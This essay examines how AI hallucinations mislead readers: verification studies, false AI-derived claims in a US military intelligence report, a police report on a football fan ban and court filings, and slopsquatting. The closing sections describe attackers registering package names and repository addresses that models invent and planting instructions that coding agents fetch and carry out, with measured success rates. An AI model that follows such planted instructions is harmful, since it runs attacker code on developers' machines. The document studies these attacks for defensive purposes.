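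In ordinary use, people often see evidence mentioned without a way to check it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. They looked at answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and to which the user had replied. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that counted these appeals made many mistakes, and correcting for them reduces the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links may also have appeared on screen but not in the saved records. Still, an analyst who read "according to the official register" in an assessment of Norvane would usually have to find the register themselves.

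### Stated doubt

In the real conversations, stated doubt was only weakly linked to users checking the answer. Biswas and Lin compared users who asked the chatbot for evidence or confirmation with users who carried on. After an answer with uncertain wording, the ratio of the first group to the second was 10% higher than after other answers. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users who saw uncertain wording were slightly more likely to ask for support and less likely to dispute the answer. The records contain only what people typed, so users who checked a claim elsewhere and were satisfied look the same as users who never checked.

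General warnings may do even less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, warnings about the risks of language models lowered trust in the models. But participants remained highly confident in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer, with no significant difference between those who saw a warning and those who did not. A warning that applies to every answer does not help readers choose which ones to check. Personal experience of hallucinations does not always change people's trust either, as 49% of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed said theirs was unchanged.

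Expressing doubt about a particular answer might work better. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented by Sohn, Hong and Park at a workshop in November 2025, reports a pilot study with six participants. Each answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that sometimes began its reply with "I'm not sure". Every reply had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it did not. After opening a source, they adopted the answer 58% of the time when the source supported it and 16% when it was unrelated.

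This effect is much larger than the one in the real conversations, but six people are too few to establish its size. Doubt also changed few final decisions. Across 60 trials for each combination of doubt and source, stated doubt reduced the number of adopted answers from 36 to 30 with unrelated sources and from 38 to 34 with supporting sources. The apparent extra benefit for unrelated sources is therefore a difference of two answers.

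The averages also imply that participants who did not open the source adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 60% of those with supporting ones, although they had no obvious way to tell which was which. Chance is a likely explanation for this difference in a study this small. Sohn and colleagues report how often people adopted answers but not how often they were right, so the pilot is evidence that doubt can prompt checking, but not that it improves accuracy.

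### Reviewing an answer in pieces

Another way to help readers find faults is to divide an answer into small parts and judge each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Theta, tried this in *EVALET* on evaluations written by a language model. Developers often use one model to score another's output, but a score of 3 out of 5 does not show which sentences lowered it. The Evalet system picks out the passages relevant to a criterion, labels what each one does and rates it separately. For instance, in an explanation of the immune system for a young child, a sentence about cells firing microscopic guns might count as engaging but unsuitable for the child's age.

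Ten people with experience of language models reviewed evaluations of short horror stories and advertisements. Each person reviewed one set with Evalet and the other with a version that gave one overall score and justification per text. They found an average of 3.4 problems in the evaluations with Evalet and 2.3 with overall scores. But they found an average of 2.7 problems in the stories and advertisements themselves with Evalet and 3.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants said that working through pieces of a text made them lose sight of its structure and coherence.

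Evalet's method, called "functional fragmentation", deliberately divides a text while still letting the reader see the whole. This has little to do with a fragmented answer, which is missing something or contradicts itself. The reader may not know that the answer has these faults.

If the analyst reviewed the Norvane assessment in this way, the false certificate would be a separate claim to check. The contradiction between the statements about Ireland and Singapore might become harder to notice, since they would be in separate pieces. No piece would contain the missing warning about unsigned updates.

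### Omissions leave nothing to notice

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements on the page, but cannot find an omission that way. A duty manager who checked the six-line summary of the remote-access incident for contradictions and opened a link for every line would have found nothing wrong, and might have trusted the summary more as a result. A note of doubt would help only if it led the manager to read the full log instead of rereading the summary.

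People also struggle to detect errors from a model's arguments alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, a result the researchers treat as showing that the two were about equally persuasive.

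Participants therefore learned whom to trust from the results rather than the quality of the arguments. In many professional tasks, the results come late or not at all. The duty manager might not discover the missing administrator account until an intruder used it.

### Showing several answers

An interface could make some hidden errors visible by showing more than one answer to the same question. Researchers tested the idea in an experiment published in 2024, using ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. In September 2023 they collected 60 pairs of replies by repeating questions, rewording them or asking whether a reply was correct. The replies in a pair differed in five ways:

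- They gave different main answers.
- They gave the same answer, but one included more supporting details.
- They gave the same answer with different details.
- They gave the same details, but one explained them more fully.
- They gave the same content in different words.

Two replies clearly contradict each other only when their main answers differ. But differences in the details can show that one reply left out a fact that the other includes.

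The experiment used one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. The 252 participants, from Britain and the United States, read one, two or three passages, then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity.

When passages disagreed about the country, participants rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension. The gain in comprehension was reliable with two passages but not with three, and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right. Without that adjustment, people who saw conflicting passages scored about the same as those who saw consistent ones.

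People were also less willing to change their answer when the passages disagreed. Among participants whose initial guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched when they saw a single passage or passages that all agreed. When one of three passages contradicted the other two, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Following the majority could also mislead people. Of the 16 who had guessed correctly and then saw two wrong passages and one right one, 11 gave up the right answer. The researchers suggest that three passages were also too many to compare carefully.

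The researchers ran simulations from these data and recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. The evidence for that threshold is weak because it comes from one question and groups of only 18 people. The threshold also doesn't account for how much harm an error could do. A second answer may be worthwhile for a decision about access to pump controls even if the model is right 98% of the time.

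The two later experiments on contradictions support the finding that people rely less on an inconsistent model, but they tested conflicts within one answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the proposal in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an artificial language, and let them question an older OpenAI model. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This group's final accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 69%. The model alone scored 75%.

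The participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's own answer. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Unlike repeating the question, asking a model to argue both sides produces an opposing case even when the model would give the same wrong answer every time. But it also produces an opposing case when the answer is true, so the disagreement is not evidence of an error.

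The benefit of repeated answers depends on how consistently the error recurs. Suppose each answer independently gives either the true version of a fact or one false version.

| Chance that each answer is false | Two answers disagree | Three answers disagree | At least two of three are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 14% | 99% |

Showing several answers to the same question exposes many of the errors that vary between answers but few of those that repeat. If each answer has a 95% chance of being wrong, a reader who trusts the majority of three will almost always be wrong, and probably more confident than after reading one. Reading several answers also takes extra time on every question, even when the answers agree. Software could compare the answers and highlight the differences, but a person would still have to find out which version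 was true.

The same arithmetic applies to omissions. If most summaries of the server incident mention the new administrator account, a second summary is likely to reveal that the first left it out. If each summary has only a 5% chance of mentioning the account, both will omit it about 90% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation to the reader.

The answers may not be independent, because they often draw on the same documents. If Norvane's brochure falsely advertises a certificate and nothing in the folder contradicts it, every assessment based on the folder is likely to repeat the claim. The analyst could read three assessments and find no disagreement about it.

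## How false answers reached intelligence reports and court filings

Once someone copies a model's false answer into a report, a letter or a court filing, later readers don't see the original exchange and may not know that anyone used a model. Journalists have described how this happened in the US military, official inquiries have examined a case in an English police force, and judges have dealt with it in lawsuits around the world.

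### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that it was false and that the military had made plans to act on it.

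Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account, in which an analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The officials who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence.

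Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called off the interception. In one unnamed source's view, the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been serious even if no fighting followed.

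The analyst had the first chance to catch the error. Comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest might not have been enough, because a smuggler would be unlikely to list nuclear components there, and a mismatch could even have looked like evidence of concealment. The analyst needed to find and read the intercept or public record that identified the cargo, because the conclusion had no basis if no such record existed.

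Writing the report was another chance to catch the error. An analyst who drafts a report by hand must choose a source to cite for each claim, and may notice that one has none. A chatbot can fill in the same report format without anyone making that choice. The analyst could also have stated in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they looked closely, so any such note was either missing or easy to overlook.

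A second analyst could have reviewed the report before it went out, but the public accounts do not state whether anyone did. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that, according to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single set of standards for verifying the output. Commanders could also have asked for a different kind of evidence, such as photographs of the ship being loaded, before they sent up aircraft. In the end, a closer look at the report was apparently enough to catch the error, and it might have worked equally well before the preparations began.

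Nobody has explained publicly how the model went wrong. It may have invented the identification, confused the ship with another one, or accurately repeated a mistake in an intercept. The analyst's question may also have assumed that the cargo was suspicious. The remedy depends on the cause. A better model might not have invented anything, but it could still have repeated a mistaken intercept. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of chatbot may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

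News outlets also differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes it to the chatbot. Both could be right if the chatbot produced the false identification and the analyst accepted it.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story to The Daily Beast, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. The account therefore rests on unnamed people whose motives for talking are unknown. Four sources are reasonable evidence that a false report led to preparations for an interception, but there is less evidence that the military came within moments of boarding.

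### A football match that never took place

The public record is much fuller for a false report by West Midlands Police, which covers the English city of Birmingham. The football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv there on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group, a panel of police and other bodies that give advice about a public event. The police wanted the group to recommend that no Maccabi fans attend, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

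Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the evidence behind that recommendation. He reported his preliminary findings to the Home Secretary on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). In February, the Home Affairs Committee, a group of members of Parliament, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which added evidence about the use of AI.

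| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | A West Midlands officer discusses the Amsterdam disorder with Dutch police by video. Nobody records the meeting, and the officer later disposes of the handwritten notes. |
| 7 October | The police brief the safety group orally. |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans. |
| 10 October | A police commander replies with a letter containing inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. |
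| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that Maccabi fans receive no tickets. |
| 24 October | The police give the group a written report that includes a match that never took place. |

The written report said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. One person from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

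The false match cannot have caused the advice of 16 October, because it first appeared in the written report eight days later. Other AI output may have contributed, since the Home Affairs Committee found that the letter of 10 October included material from an AI search. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. Nobody can measure how much this affected their recommendation.

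The written report still mattered because the group met on 24 October to reconsider the risk, after heavy public criticism of the ban, and its chair had asked for information robust enough for members to rely on. Some later accounts merge this review with the original decision. For example, in its August update on the case, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) describes the 24 October briefing as having underpinned the decision to ban fans, but the briefing could have underpinned only the decision to keep the ban in place.

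### The checks that the police and the safety group missed

Whoever searched for Maccabi's earlier matches could have checked the answer against a published list of fixtures in a minute or two, far less time than it takes to verify most claims in an intelligence report. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

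The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material. Cooke found that some of the information in the written report had not passed through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. This would have been a serious failure even without AI, because a rumour from social media or a misremembered conversation could have reached the safety group the same way.

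Senior officers did not catch the errors either. Cooke reports that the most senior level of the force appears to have approved the written report, which repeated false statements from the earlier letter. An approving officer who assumes that the intelligence staff have checked the facts will concentrate on whether the recommendation is sensible, but in this case the staff had not checked everything.

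The safety group could have questioned the evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, and concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive in politically sensitive cases. Council officials and fire service members have little reason to expect an invented football match in a police report.

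People outside the process exposed the errors. In November, *The Sunday Times* obtained the written report and asked the Dutch police about it, who did not recognise parts of the account. Members of Parliament then questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford. On 1 December, he denied that the West Ham match came from an AI search and attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January, he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, 80 days after the group had received the report.

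The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Later evidence suggested that staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee, which had specifically asked about AI in December, criticised Guildford for not finding out.

### How much of the blame belongs to the software

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The other seven made the disorder in Amsterdam, or the threat from Maccabi fans, seem greater than the evidence supported. The table lists five of them.

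| Claim in the written report | Evidence that Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | The Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200. |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a member of a pro-Palestinian group. |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | An official Dutch report mentions one alleged assault on one driver. |
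| Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags. | The Dutch police described one such incident, and official reports record three incidents involving flags. |
| Several police officers suffered injuries. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

All seven errors exaggerated the danger. If they had been independent and equally likely to exaggerate or understate it, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. They were not independent, but the pattern is still hard to explain as random mistakes. Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee both concluded that the police showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

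This can happen without a chatbot, as it did with the figure of 5,000 officers. The Dutch police told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a match in Paris involving the Israeli national team. West Midlands Police's own records gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam. Guildford later told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption".

AI may have contributed to more than the West Ham claim. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, but its report does not trace every claim to its origin. A chatbot could have strengthened the existing bias, particularly if someone asked it for examples of violence by Maccabi fans. Even so, the force had official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river, and could have found the contradiction by comparing its own documents.

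The timing also suggests that the AI search supported a view that the police already held. They already preferred to exclude away fans when the group's chair wrote on 9 October to ask for a clearer rationale, and the AI-derived claims appeared in their reply. The timing is not conclusive, because someone may have run the search earlier. The police also had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people had called on others to arm themselves before the match, so the group might well have given the same advice without Copilot.

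Guildford has since retired. The IOPC is investigating him, another senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct, though disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). This removes one source of false claims, but it would not have corrected the number of Dutch officers.

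### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation shows where to find the decision. A false citation is therefore much easier to check than a claim about secret intelligence. The lawyer can look it up before filing, and the opposing side or the judge's staff can do so afterwards.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal lawsuit in New York, 14 of the 60 cases that a lawyer cited did not exist. The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost without a trial. Anyone who looked up five of the 60 cases at random would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one fake case, and looking up ten would have raised the chance to about 95%.

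Checking a few citations can show that a filing is unreliable, but the lawyer still has to look up every case to correct it. A lawyer in Louisiana instead asked the chatbot to correct its own errors, which is a weak check because the same model writes the correction. The new version may look more trustworthy only because it appears to have been corrected.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, an online legal service, of 3,609 documented errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A clerk who checks only whether each case exists could therefore miss nearly half of the errors. To find the rest, someone has to read the relevant passage of the decision.

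Tools built for legal research also make mistakes, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools may have improved since then, but lawyers still need to check their answers.

Courts have responded to similar errors very differently. Legal Reader lists warnings, orders to correct a filing, large fines, suspension and referral to the bodies that discipline lawyers. The recorded financial penalties total more than $1.15 million. The outcome in *Flycatcher* gives lawyers a strong reason to spend an hour checking citations, but those who expect only a warning have less reason to do so.

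Invented material has also appeared in judges' own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal case in Mississippi about a law limiting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. The judge temporarily blocked the law in an order that cited a non-existent appeal decision, misidentified parties, quoted invented legislative text and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the court acknowledged that the draft should never have entered the official record.

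The judge described the errors as clerical and said they had not affected the legal reasoning. In October 2026, a federal appeals court rejected this explanation, cancelled a later order blocking the law and sent the case to a different judge. It objected to the invented material and also accused the original court of ignoring and manipulating the governing law. In Oklahoma, a state judge has admitted using ChatGPT to research an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

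An invented citation can do more damage in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, which is a request that everyone expects to favour one side. An order takes effect even if part of its reasoning is false, and the losing side may have to comply while it prepares a challenge.

### Why the number of court cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a widely cited public list of such cases. The legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the list contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, when Charlotin updated it on 10 October 2026. An April copy of Charlotin's list contained 1,352. The total grew by about 62% in six months, but this does not mean that lawyers or chatbots became 62% more likely to make mistakes.

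Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where a court discussed the alleged use of AI without confirming it. The list omits false citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that a judge ignored. It also doesn't count filings that people prepared with AI and that contained nothing invented.

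The number of recorded cases depends on several factors:

recorded cases = filings × share with invented material × share of those that someone notices × share of those that lead to a suitable decision

The list can gain more cases each year even as the share of filings with invented material falls. Suppose people use AI to prepare 1,000,000 filings in a year, 1% contain invented material, someone notices 10% of these, and half of the discoveries lead to a decision that qualifies for the list. The list gains 500 cases. If the share with invented material falls to 0.5% the following year, but judges and opponents have become more alert and notice 30%, the list gains 750 cases, with the other figures unchanged.

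The running total also makes the recent trend look clearer than it is. Charlotin's list had 574 US cases from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025, according to Legal Reader. LawDistrict used that pace to project 1,200 to 1,300 US cases for 2026. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of the year. Both findings can be true, because a very busy first quarter could lift the half-year total above that for 2025 even if the second quarter was quieter.

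If the decline continues, LawDistrict's projection will probably prove too high. The reason for the decline is less clear. Models may be inventing fewer cases, lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them. The researchers may also not have found some recent decisions yet, in which case adding them later would shrink the decline.

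LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases on the list involved people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision. If the same share applies to the 1,492 US cases in October, the remaining 40%, or about 600 cases, involved lawyers or other professionals.

Counts from different lists are hard to compare. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but its total includes both suspected and confirmed cases. To estimate how often professional filings contain invented material, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no opponent had challenged.

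### Lost provenance and borrowed authority

The three kinds of case differ in how easily a reader could test the false claim and in who had a reason to try.

| | Chinese ship | Football match | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next reader received | A standard intelligence report | A police report to a safety group | A lawyer's brief or a judge's order |
| How a reader could test the claim | By examining the intelligence behind it, some of it secret | By looking at a list of fixtures | By looking up the cited case |
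| Who had a strong reason to test it | Officials about to order the interception | Critics of the ban, journalists and members of Parliament | The opposing side |

In all three cases, false content became more convincing as it moved further from the chat. Rewriting it removed its provenance, the record of where a statement came from and who or what produced it. Ynet describes the standard intelligence report as a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Readers associate the format with the checks that normally come before it, but AI can reproduce the format in seconds, whether or not anyone has done those checks.

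In a hypothetical example, analysts have checked 90% of the reports reaching a commander, and these are right 95% of the time. The other 10% contain unchecked chatbot output and are right 70% of the time. If the commander can't tell the two kinds apart, each report appears to have a 92.5% chance of being right, so a commander who requires 90% confidence before boarding a ship would act on every report. With accurate labels, the same commander would act on the checked reports and ask for more evidence about the others.

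Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, but not why commanders accepted the report, since they apparently did not know a machine had identified the cargo. They trusted the analyst, the command that issued the report and the usual procedure. Warning commanders about chatbots would have helped little unless they could tell which reports relied on one.

Even without AI, people lose track of where information came from. The figure of 5,000 police officers referred to Paris and became false when someone applied it to Amsterdam. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had thrown away the notes that might have shown what they said. AI makes the problem worse because it quickly produces a finished document in whatever style the user requests, and readers may question a polished page less than a rough note with gaps.

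An opponent can make up for some of this loss. An opposing lawyer benefits from showing that the other side's cases do not exist, can search the same legal databases, and usually has time to do so before the judge rules. No one in the safety group had the job of arguing for the Maccabi fans, and the group gave its advice before outsiders saw the written report. The crew of the Chinese ship knew what was on board but had no opportunity to see the American report.

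Most professional documents are more like the police report or the intelligence report than a court filing, because no opposing party reads them. If the analyst at the water company copies the false certificate into the supplier register, the entry might read "ISO 27001: current", with the analyst's name and the date beside it. Norvane Controls benefits from the mistake and has little reason to correct it. A rival supplier would have reason to object but can't see the register. The next time someone asks a model about Norvane, the model may retrieve that entry and cite the water company's own records as evidence of the certificate.

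## How attackers exploit invented names

An invented package name can be more dangerous than the false entry in the supplier register, because a criminal can publish code under it. Suppose a developer at the water company asks a coding model for a program that collects pressure readings from Norvane's devices. The model writes the program and includes a command to install "norvane-telemetry", a package Norvane has never published. If nobody has used that name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But if a criminal has published a package under it, the command succeeds and the criminal's code can run on the developer's computer.

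A package is a bundle of ready-made code that someone publishes under a name for others to use. A registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public catalogue that stores packages and delivers them on request. A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to run, and it often has dependencies of its own. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

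Criminals have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for people to type them by mistake. Registering names that models invent is called slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who suggested it in a conversation in April 2025.

### Lanyado's empty package

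The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the danger in 2023, after GPT-3.5 recommended at least one non-existent package in response to almost 30% of 457 questions. Lanyado reported a larger test in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024. One invented package name that kept appearing was "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool with that name, but developers install it through a package called huggingface_hub.

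Lanyado published an empty package named huggingface-cli, and a second one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. A public code repository for research by the Chinese company Alibaba also included instructions for installing it.

*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads and says it is unclear whether they came from AI answers, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily assume the package had the same name. The test is therefore good evidence that people will install whatever is published under a plausible wrong name, but weaker evidence that a model's answer led them to it.

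### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from any installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which it would use for the task. Then they checked each name against lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

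Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. There were 205,474 distinct invented names, so each appeared about twice on average.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times to see whether the same name came back. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The test covered four models and only Python, and it repeated each prompt word for word, whereas two developers with the same problem would probably phrase it differently.

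How often the same invented name recurs matters more to an attacker than how often models invent names overall, because registering a name catches only people who receive that exact name. The table compares two hypothetical models that each answer 100,000 questions and invent at most one package per answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invented package | 20% | 2% |
| Different invented names, all equally common | 20,000 | 4 |
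| Answers that contain any one of those names | 1 | 500 |

Model A makes ten times as many mistakes as Model B, but an attacker who registers one of its invented names reaches only one developer, compared with 500 for Model B. A developer who compared only their overall error rates would choose Model B, which is easier to exploit. Repeated names also help defenders, who can find the common ones by asking the same questions.

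### Current models and coding agents

In April 2026, Churilov ran the earlier study's prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial models.

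Smaller open models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages suggested by eight models, some of them very small, did not exist.

These rates depend on careful counting. Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as errors. A Python program can load a package under a different name from the one on PyPI. For example, it loads PyYAML as "yaml". In the study of eight models, counting Python's built-in modules as missing packages would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

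All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of the times a model mentioned one. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, outsiders cannot register all 104, because the registries block some and reserve others for particular organisations.

Churilov did not test coding agents, which can look up a package before they install it. The security company Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). If 4% of those names were invented, an agent would try to install 14 non-existent packages a month. Somebody registered about 1% of Churilov's invented names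 within six months. At that rate, the agent would install a package under an invented name about once every seven months. This is a rough estimate, because agents may invent fewer names than models without tools, and most of the registered packages may be harmless.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested agents with repositories instead of packages. A repository's address on GitHub, a site where developers share code, includes its owner's name. Users often give an agent only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner. The models they tested got the owner wrong for 92% of recent popular repositories. This fits the earlier finding that models guess when they have rarely seen a fact.

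Spira and colleagues then registered some of the wrong addresses and placed instructions for the agents there. Coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, fetched the researchers' repository in 35% to 100% of trials and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65%. When asked to install a "skill", a set of instructions for an agent, personal assistants carried out the planted instructions in 40% to 100% of trials. The researchers chose targets that models were likely to get wrong, so agents would fail much less often in ordinary use.

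### Tests, accidents and attacks

Lanyado's package and the agent experiments were demonstrations by researchers. They show that an attack could work, but not that criminals have carried one out.

The best-documented accident involves "react-codeshift", which appears to combine the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. No package had that name until Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered it in January 2026 to keep it from attackers. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), the name came from a single batch of instructions that an AI had written for agents and no person had reviewed. Other developers copied the files, spreading the name to 237 repositories, and agents were still trying to install the package every day. The link to AI is much clearer here than in Lanyado's test.

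A similar accident can begin with a company's own documentation. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes researchers who registered unclaimed package names mentioned on companies' websites. In less than an hour, a large company's coding agent contacted the researchers' server. The agent followed its source correctly, so a model that never invented anything would have done the same.

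Evidence of deliberate attacks is thinner. The Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, published by Root.cz, counts PhantomRaven, a set of malicious npm packages, among the first large campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. Koi Security exposed the packages in October 2025 and linked their names to ones that models invent. Xygeni describes another malicious package, "unused-imports", whose name models had produced in place of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. In both cases, it is impossible to tell from the names alone where the attackers got them or how victims found them. A person could also shorten the real plugin's name to "unused-imports", for example.

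Churilov started with the invented names and checked who had registered them. By November 2026, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Attackers may have chosen those names before any model suggested them, because people were likely to enter them when mistyping or misremembering real ones.

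Churilov's list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public for six months. In that time, only one of the 104 published names was registered, almost the same proportion as among the unpublished names (24 of 2,178). This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase in the registration rate, and it did not test whether attackers were generating their own lists.

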